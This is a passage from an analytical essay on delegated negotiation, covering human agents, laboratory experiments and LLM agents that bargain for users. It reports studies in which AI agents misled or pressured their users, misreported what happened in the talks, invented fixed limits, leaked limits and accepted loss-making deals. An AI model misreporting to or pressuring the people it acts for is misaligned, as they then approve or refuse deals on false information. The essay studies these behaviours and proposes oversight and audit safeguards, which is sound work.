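A home owner knows what staying in her house is worth to her, but the lowest offer she should accept also depends on what the next buyer would pay, which her agent can judge better. Agents know the market whether they sell their own houses or a client's, so Levitt and Syverson's main comparison, between those two kinds of sale, is better evidence about agents' interests than about their private knowledge. Levitt and Syverson also report larger distortions where agents have a greater information advantage. Among these field studies, that result comes closest to testing the effect of private knowledge, though the effect is haste rather than delay.

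Lack of skill can also prevent a sale. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) examined 10.4 million listings and found that houses listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, especially during the housing bust. They describe commission rates as fixed, so differences in pay probably do not explain the gap. However, owners of hard-to-sell houses may be more likely to end up with an inexperienced agent. The study does not compare agents by how well they know their clients' limits.

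### Delegates in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid the problem that different kinds of people hire different delegates. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, noted that people bargaining face to face in a laboratory almost always reach an efficient deal, whereas real negotiations often seem to break down. They proposed that this is because delegates conduct real negotiations. In their experiment, bargaining through delegates was substantially less efficient than bargaining between principals.

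This is evidence that using a delegate can itself do harm, but inefficiency can mean lost deals as well as late ones. The experiment compares delegates with principals rather than delegates who keep the reservation value secret with delegates who share it, so it cannot show how much the secrecy contributes.

The choice of delegate may be part of the problem. In experiments reported in *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining* (Hagmann and Feiler, 2020), principals picked delegates who were too aggressive and whose views were more polarised than those of the potential delegates in general. The principals were worse off than if they had been assigned delegates at random, and both sides could have done better by picking less aggressive ones.

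An invented example shows how this can happen. Two sides divide 100, and each can send a delegate who insists on at least 40, 50 or 60. If the two demands total at most 100, the delegates agree and split the rest. With delegates picked at random, a third of the talks fail, and each side gets 33.3 on average. If both principals choose the toughest delegate, every negotiation fails. A principal who expects to face the toughest delegate does best by sending the mildest one and taking 40.

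Schelling overlooks this danger when he advises using a tough delegate, because he assumes that the opponent will give way. In Hagmann and Feiler's results, the harm comes from selecting delegates with extreme views. The delegates need not know more than their principals, and bargaining ends in impasse rather than a late agreement.

A delegate may also dispute more readily if somebody else pays for the dispute. Ashenfelter and Currie (1990), in *Negotiator Behavior and the Occurrence of Disputes*, discuss collective bargaining under compulsory arbitration, in which an arbitrator settles the terms if negotiators fail to agree. They argue that arbitration can help explain failed negotiations more generally. They study whether the two sides agree, and do not isolate the effect of what the negotiators know about their principals' limits.

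Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and colleagues measured how often bargainers failed to agree in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*. Subjects disagreed less often when disputes cost more, and far less often when no arbitrator was available and a dispute destroyed the whole amount at stake. They also disagreed less when the arbitrator's award was harder to predict, which suggests that they disliked risk. Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's last offer, did not reduce disputes compared with conventional arbitration, although many had expected it to.

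A union officer who keeps his salary during a dispute bears less of its cost than the members do. The experiment suggests that this should make him quicker to disagree. But it varied the arbitration rules and the cost of disputes, so applying its results to delegates is an inference. A test would give delegates different shares of the cost while keeping the principals' losses the same.

### The missing experiment

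To isolate the effect of a secret reservation value, an experiment has to give the same secret to a principal, a loyal delegate and a delegate with his own interests, and then record how long each takes to reach agreement. It also needs a fourth group, in which the delegate has his own interests but no secret, because those interests alone might cause a long delay.

The experiment uses the rules and numbers from the tram line example. One subject plays the city and makes all the offers, while a computer draws a cost of 20 or 60 with the same probabilities as before. All gains and fees shrink by a tenth after each refusal, and the talks end after at most 30 rounds, when less than 5 per cent of the value is left. Both delegates receive the usual 5 per cent share, and the delegate with his own interests also earns the fee of 0.1 a round. The city knows how the delegate is paid, and the principal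 cannot intervene.

The last column gives the waits that follow from the earlier calculations for talks without a time limit.

| Who bargains for the firm | Who knows the cost | Predicted average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Principal | 0.60 |
| Loyal delegate | Delegate | 0.60 |
| Delegate with a fee for each round | Delegate | 0.97 |
| Delegate with a fee for each round | Everyone | 0 |

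If the loyal delegate takes longer to reach agreement than the principal, people bargain differently with somebody else's money, which the theory does not predict. The effect of the fee is the difference in delay between the loyal delegate and the delegate with the fee when only the delegate knows the cost. If a delegate with the fee is slow even when everyone knows the cost, private information is not needed to explain the delay.

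The predicted difference of 0.37 rounds between these two delegates is small compared with the normal variation between negotiations. If subjects behaved as the theory predicts, an experimenter would need about 120 independent negotiations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. A larger fee would widen the difference, but a fee above 0.2 would leave no room for a deal when the cost is 60.

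The bargainer should have the same real money at stake in every group. The experimenter can arrange this by paying delegates more per point than principals who bargain in person. Principals should see only the final result and should not choose whether to use the same delegate again. Otherwise, delegates might hold out to look skilled or tough, as they do in the models of career concerns.

The experimenter should also vary the time between offers while keeping the loss per minute the same. If the delay comes from screening, it should almost disappear when the city can make an offer every few seconds. If it lasts as many minutes as before, there would have to be another explanation, such as signalling by waiting.

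A further version could reproduce Kosterina's assumptions by replacing the fee with a private benefit or burden from signing and letting the principal take over before any round. Another could impose takeovers at random. If the earlier calculations are right, the principal's freedom to take over should mainly lower the price, while random takeovers should prolong the talks even when offers are frequent.

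If the person playing the city knows about the fee, they will change their offers, so a longer wait does not prove that the delegate is stalling. To measure stalling directly, the experimenter could replace that person with a computer that offers 70 in every round and tell the subjects that the offer will never change. Principals and loyal delegates should then accept at once, whatever the cost. A delegate with the fee should also accept at once if the cost is 20. If the cost is 60, he earns 0.5 by signing in the first round but about 0.98 by waiting until the last round to sign, much as lawyers paid by the hour settle just before the trial. By then, the firm's gain of 10 has shrunk to less than 0.5.

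## AI systems that bargain for people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can bargain by exchanging messages and offers, and companies have begun to let them negotiate real contracts. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Whether such an agent is in the tram manager's position depends on how it learned its principal's limit.

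### When only the AI agent knows the limit

If the user types in a limit, the user and the AI agent both have that information. In a test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), a car owner instructs an AI agent to ask for $15,000 and accept no less than $12,000. If the agent turns down $13,000, the owner can see that the offer was above the limit, just as the home owner could after telling her estate agent what her house was worth to her.

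Only the AI agent knows the user's limit when it has inferred that limit from material the user has not worked through. For example, the tram firm's director could give an agent the soil survey, the suppliers' quotes and the accounts of earlier projects, and have it estimate the cost. An agent with access to somebody's bank records and messages might work out how badly they need to sell their house by June.

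Unlike a human manager, an AI agent can report its estimate of the principal's reservation value in seconds and at almost no cost. In Kosterina's model, even a tiny reporting cost stops the manager from telling the director anything useful, but an AI agent that follows instructions will answer when its principal asks. The principal can therefore learn the value more easily from an AI agent, provided that the estimate is right.

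An AI agent that bargains for a person may not know that person's reservation value. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and AI agents then traded for them. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but a second board was presumably worth much less to him than the first.

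A user may also know the limit but fail to communicate it to the agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. People differed in "machine fluency", the paper's term for the ability to make an agent pursue what one wants.

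### Deals, rounds and broken limits

Liang and Xu's experiment is close to the bargaining models. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, for at most ten rounds. Only the buyer's agent knows whether demand will be high or low, and a buyer with low demand can afford to pay less. Both agents know how quickly a deal loses value for each side. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. The table covers the 2,160 in which one of nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself.

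| Models | Talks that ended in a deal | Average rounds | Talks that ended in a loss-making deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Older generation | 96.8% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All | 98.9% | 2.98 | 6.5% |

In equilibrium, agreement would have taken 1.25 rounds on average. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, the extra rounds alone reduced the possible gain by about a fifth.

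The buyer's private knowledge of its demand explains little of this delay. In equilibrium, buyers with low demand settle about half a round later than buyers with high demand, because they have to show that their limit is tight. The models' low-demand buyers settled only 0.2 rounds later, and both kinds of buyer took far longer than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rules of thumb. For instance, sellers who made the first offer proposed a quantity suited to average demand instead of one that would reveal the buyer's demand.

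The loss-making deals came mostly from two models that do not reason step by step before they answer. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such deals in 36 per cent of its talks and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent, although both had instructions to refuse them. Buyers made these mistakes more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to compare a payment with a known cost, while a buyer has to estimate profit from uncertain demand. An agent that infers its principal's limit from records has to make a similarly difficult estimate.

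In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each side had a private reservation price, so neither knew whether any price would suit both. The model that won the largest share of the gains also closed the most deals. It opened with an extreme offer and conceded gradually. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. These results suggest that screening works with language models, and that patience need not mean fewer deals. But the researchers also saw models accept prices beyond their limits and fail to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides.

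Other experiments are more informative about price than about delay. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real consumer products. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's summary, describes 100 products and five budget levels, with larger models doing better as both buyers and sellers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* likewise reports that agents differed widely in negotiating skill. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that it included 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market where agents also search for trading partners, so a slow deal there may reflect time spent searching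 rather than bargaining.

In Project Deal, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users to approve any of them. Anthropic also ran simulated versions in which some users had a weaker model. An agent based on the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Yet even users who had stated their own prices could not tell how well their agent had bargained. Users rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one on a seven-point scale.

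### Leaked limits and invented ones

An agent can lose the advantage of a secret limit by revealing it. In Li and Shi's test, the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take, and the agent must not reveal that it is $12,000. In Project Deal, an agent looking for a bicycle announced that it had up to $100 to spend, its user's whole budget, but still got one for $65 after the seller had asked for $75. This single case does not show how common such leaks are.

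Agents also claim limits that do not exist. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. When agents had no user to consult, they presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.9 per cent of negotiations. When one side's agent could consult a simulated user, the rate rose to 17.4 per cent. One user called a price a target rather than a minimum, and the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

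False claims make true ones less believable. Suppose one agent in five has a hard limit and always mentions it. If 2.9 per cent of the others falsely claim to have one, an opponent who hears the claim should be about 90 per cent confident that it is true. If 17.4 per cent do, that confidence should fall to 59 per cent. An agent with a tight limit would then have a greater need for a costly signal, such as waiting.

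### What changes when a user takes part

The same experiment gives the best evidence on users who stay involved. When the user stayed involved, agents made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 when they bargained alone, and the user's payout was 13.7 per cent higher. The longer talks were not stalling, because the user gained from them.

In most of these runs, the user held the private information and the agent had to ask for it. Pan and colleagues also gave it to both in runs with four of the models. The gain from having a user was then 24.2 per cent, almost the same as the 24.0 per cent when only the user had the information. They did not test a user who knows less than the agent and can overrule it, which is the tram director's situation.

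In about 13 per cent of the talks, agents also misled their users by misreporting the negotiation or leaving out an important alternative. For example, one agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had not said so. The rate of misleading or unduly pressing the user varied widely between models, from 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, so it does not seem to be a successful tactic. But a user who relies on her agent for information about the talks may approve or refuse a deal for the wrong reason.

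The next four arguments are inferences. They apply the earlier models to AI agents, and the experiments test them only in part.

### Inference: an agent that loses nothing by waiting must wait longer to be believed

A human delegate with a share of the profit loses money as the talks continue, but a language model has no income to lose. How long it will hold out depends on its training and instructions, which the opponent usually cannot see.

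In the signalling version of the tram case, the city pays 60 at once, or 80 after a wait long enough to deter an agent whose firm has low costs from holding out. A more patient agent has to wait longer, as the salaried manager did, and the firm still loses a tenth of the deal's value each round.

| Agent's discount factor δ | Credible wait in rounds | Value of the deal to a high-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
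| 0.9 | 3.85 | 13.3 |
| 0.95 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 1 | no wait is long enough | – |

An agent that is indifferent to time therefore can't prove anything by waiting. Its user could write the firm's own discount factor into the instructions, and if the city believed this, the wait would return to 3.85 rounds. But users can have reason to make their agents more patient than they are. Liang and Xu calculated what principals with a real discount factor of 0.7 would earn under different instructions. For seven of the nine models, a seller earned the most on average by giving its agent a factor of 0.9. An opponent that knew this would want to see a longer wait.

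Liang and Xu's measurements support the direction of the argument. Talks averaged 2.63 rounds when the buyer had a discount factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, 3.39 rounds when both had 0.9, and 4.02 rounds when the instructions did not mention discounting.

Even then, the agents used less than half of the ten rounds available. The premise most likely to fail is that the agent will hold out long enough for the delay to convey information. Current models tend to settle before that point, and training can encourage this. When Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller models on examples of negotiations, the models won better terms but closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but lost some of the improvement in terms, because the reward was the same for walking away from a bad deal as for accepting one. More capable models may concede less readily.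 In Liang and Xu's data, flagship models took half a round longer than older ones, and GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini as a seller partly by holding out longer.

### Inference: a provider that charges by use gains from more rounds

Companies that supply language models often charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so they earn more from longer talks, just as the tram manager earned a fee for each round without a deal. But the manager also had a 5 per cent share of the profit, which gave him a reason to finish. A provider with no share in the deal has no such reason, so in theory a profit of even one cent per offer gives it an incentive to prolong the talks forever.

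Suppose the provider earns one cent per offer, and its agents make 2.1 extra offers per negotiation, the difference Pan and colleagues observed when a user took part. A user haggling over a bicycle would hardly notice the cost, but over ten million negotiations the provider would earn an extra $210,000.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside those of its user. A provider that charges by use would be a shadow principal with an interest in longer bargaining. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee would also be one, but it would prefer a quick deal because it pays for every extra round itself. One that takes a commission on each deal would resemble the estate agents who sell their clients' houses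 too soon.

The argument assumes that the provider's interest affects how the agent bargains, and this premise is the most likely to fail. The model does not receive the fee, so somebody would have to design or train it to prolong talks, or leave such a habit in place because it is profitable. Present training seems to favour closing deals. A provider that charges for reasoning could also earn more from a faster agreement, since GPT-5.2's negotiations became shorter when Liang and Xu let it reason for longer before each move. Neither they nor Pan and colleagues varied how the provider was paid, so the experiments do not show whether billing affects delay.

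### Inference: the opponent may wait for the human

Many systems ask a person to approve a deal or to step in when talks stall. This can work like a takeover by the principal. If the opponent expects to face a human who knows less than the AI agent, it may hold back its better offers until that person gets involved.

Suppose the tram firm's AI agent has worked out the cost, and the director takes over after three refused offers without seeing its estimate. The city can make three offers that the agent will refuse whatever the cost. The director learns nothing from these refusals, so she still expects a cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 and accepts a payment of 28. This plan is worth 0.9³ × 72 = 52.5 to the city at the start, compared with 42.96 from haggling with a loyal and informed delegate. The firm gains nothing on average and loses 32 if the ground is soft. The city does better with this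 plan than by haggling unless the director takes over after five or more refusals.

Fast rounds make the problem worse if a set number of refusals brings in the director. At ten seconds a round, the city reaches the director in half a minute and gains almost the full 72.

If a person can only accept or reject deals that the agent has already accepted, she never sees an offer below the agent's limit, so the city gains nothing by waiting for her. The city may gain by waiting if she can accept an offer that the agent has refused. Pan and colleagues tested the first, safer form of approval with a user who already knew her own preferences. The gain from having a user fell from 24.0 to 22.5 per cent when they removed her right to refuse the final deal, so most of the gain did not depend on that right.

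The opponent will wait only if it plans several moves ahead and knows when a person will appear. This premise is the most likely to fail when the opponent is another AI agent. Liang and Xu's sellers did not even choose their opening offers to separate one kind of buyer from another. But a company that negotiates with the same software thousands of times could learn by trial and error that refusing to concede brings in a more generous person. The inference also fails if the person has read the agent's estimate, because the opponent then faces an informed bargainer either way.

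### Inference: fast rounds remove screening delay but not signalling delay

In the tram line example, the city makes at most three offers, however long each round lasts. If two AI agents exchange an offer every ten seconds, screening delays the deal by no more than 20 seconds. Signalling by waiting still takes nearly four months, or about a million rounds, because the wait has to cost enough to deter a low-cost firm.

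Liang and Xu calculate the losses in their experiment by reducing the value of a deal by a fixed fraction per round, although a round between language models takes seconds. They describe the resulting figures as a stress test. A real firm would lose almost nothing from two extra rounds if the only delay were those seconds, but it would lose much more if each round had to wait for a manager's approval. If each approval took a day, the three offers in the tram case could take two days.

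Signalling delay depends on the limit staying secret until the wait is over, and this is the premise most likely to fail with present models. An agent that reveals its limit when the opponent asks has no need to prove it by waiting. The agents may then agree at once, but at a price that leaves the revealing agent's principal with almost nothing. Quick agreement between AI agents is therefore poor evidence that they have solved the problem of delay, because one of them may have revealed its principal's limit.

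Fast screening also has a weakness. A program can hold to a final price more firmly than a person who is tempted to raise it. The talks would then end in seconds, but if the ground were soft, they would end without an agreement to build the tram line.

### Design choices

The user should see the agent's estimate of the limit, and the records it is based on, before the first offer. The director can then correct an obvious mistake, and the city gains nothing by waiting for her to step in. If the agent's estimate is a range, she can decide in advance how much risk of a loss to accept.

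A separate program could hold the limit and block any acceptance that breaks it, while the language model that writes to the opponent works with only an asking price and a schedule of concessions. The model then could not leak the limit. An opponent might still learn it by watching which deals the program blocks, so the check should happen before the model sends its acceptance. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models anyway, because those models often accepted losses.

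They also recommend capping the number of rounds. A cap prevents endless exchanges and limits the bill, and a cap of ten rounds would rarely have prevented a deal in their experiment. But a cap is also a deadline, which helps whichever side makes the last offer. If the city makes all the offers and knows the cap, it can hold back until the last round, as it could when the manager's authority ended after three months. With ten rounds of ten seconds each, the city would wait only a minute and a half and lose almost nothing by doing so. The firm should keep the cap private or make sure that its own agent has the last offer. If the aim is only to limit cost, a fixed price for the whole negotiation would do that without creating a deadline.

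A user can take part at the start of the talks, during them or at the end. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that studies of autonomous negotiation have tended to leave out how much control the user keeps. Pan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, with payouts measured against talks without a user.

| User's part in the talks | Change in the user's payout | Talks in which the agent misled or unduly pressed the user |
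|---|---|---|
| Gives real answers throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Gives real answers only before the talks | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives only empty replies | about zero | 8.6% |

A proper conversation at the start provides about half of the benefit. A user who only tells the agent to use its own judgement gains nothing and still receives misleading reports. Frequent requests for approval may lead users to do this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and describes a feature that lets them approve a whole plan in advance. For a negotiation, the plan could include the estimated limit, the opening offer and the conditions for contacting the user.

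Those conditions could include new information about the cost or an offer within the agent's margin of error. They should not include a fixed number of refusals, because the opponent can refuse at will. When one of them is met, the user should receive the offers and the estimate directly from the system's records, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.

Access to the records is not enough by itself, because a person or another program has to compare what the agent reported with what happened. When Pan and colleagues let the simulated user read the whole exchange between the two agents, the rate at which the agent misled or unduly pressed the user was 13.9 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent when the user could not read it. Pan and colleagues used a language model to make the comparison. On 20 negotiations that one of the researchers also checked by hand, the model's judgements matched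 the researcher's well but not perfectly.

For a later audit, the system should log the time and content of every offer, every message to the user, the agent's instructions, the model version and the charges for each round. It should also record the estimated limit before the talks begin and whenever it changes. Otherwise, an agent that refused 70 could justify the refusal afterwards by claiming a higher cost, as the tram manager can.

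A log cannot show what would have happened if the agent had accepted, but an auditor can run the agent again. She could give a copy the same records and instructions, tell it that the city will offer 70 in every round, and see whether it accepts. If it keeps refusing even though it estimates the cost at below 70, it is either stalling or failing to follow its instructions. A firm cannot repeat a negotiation this way with a human manager, who would remember the first one.
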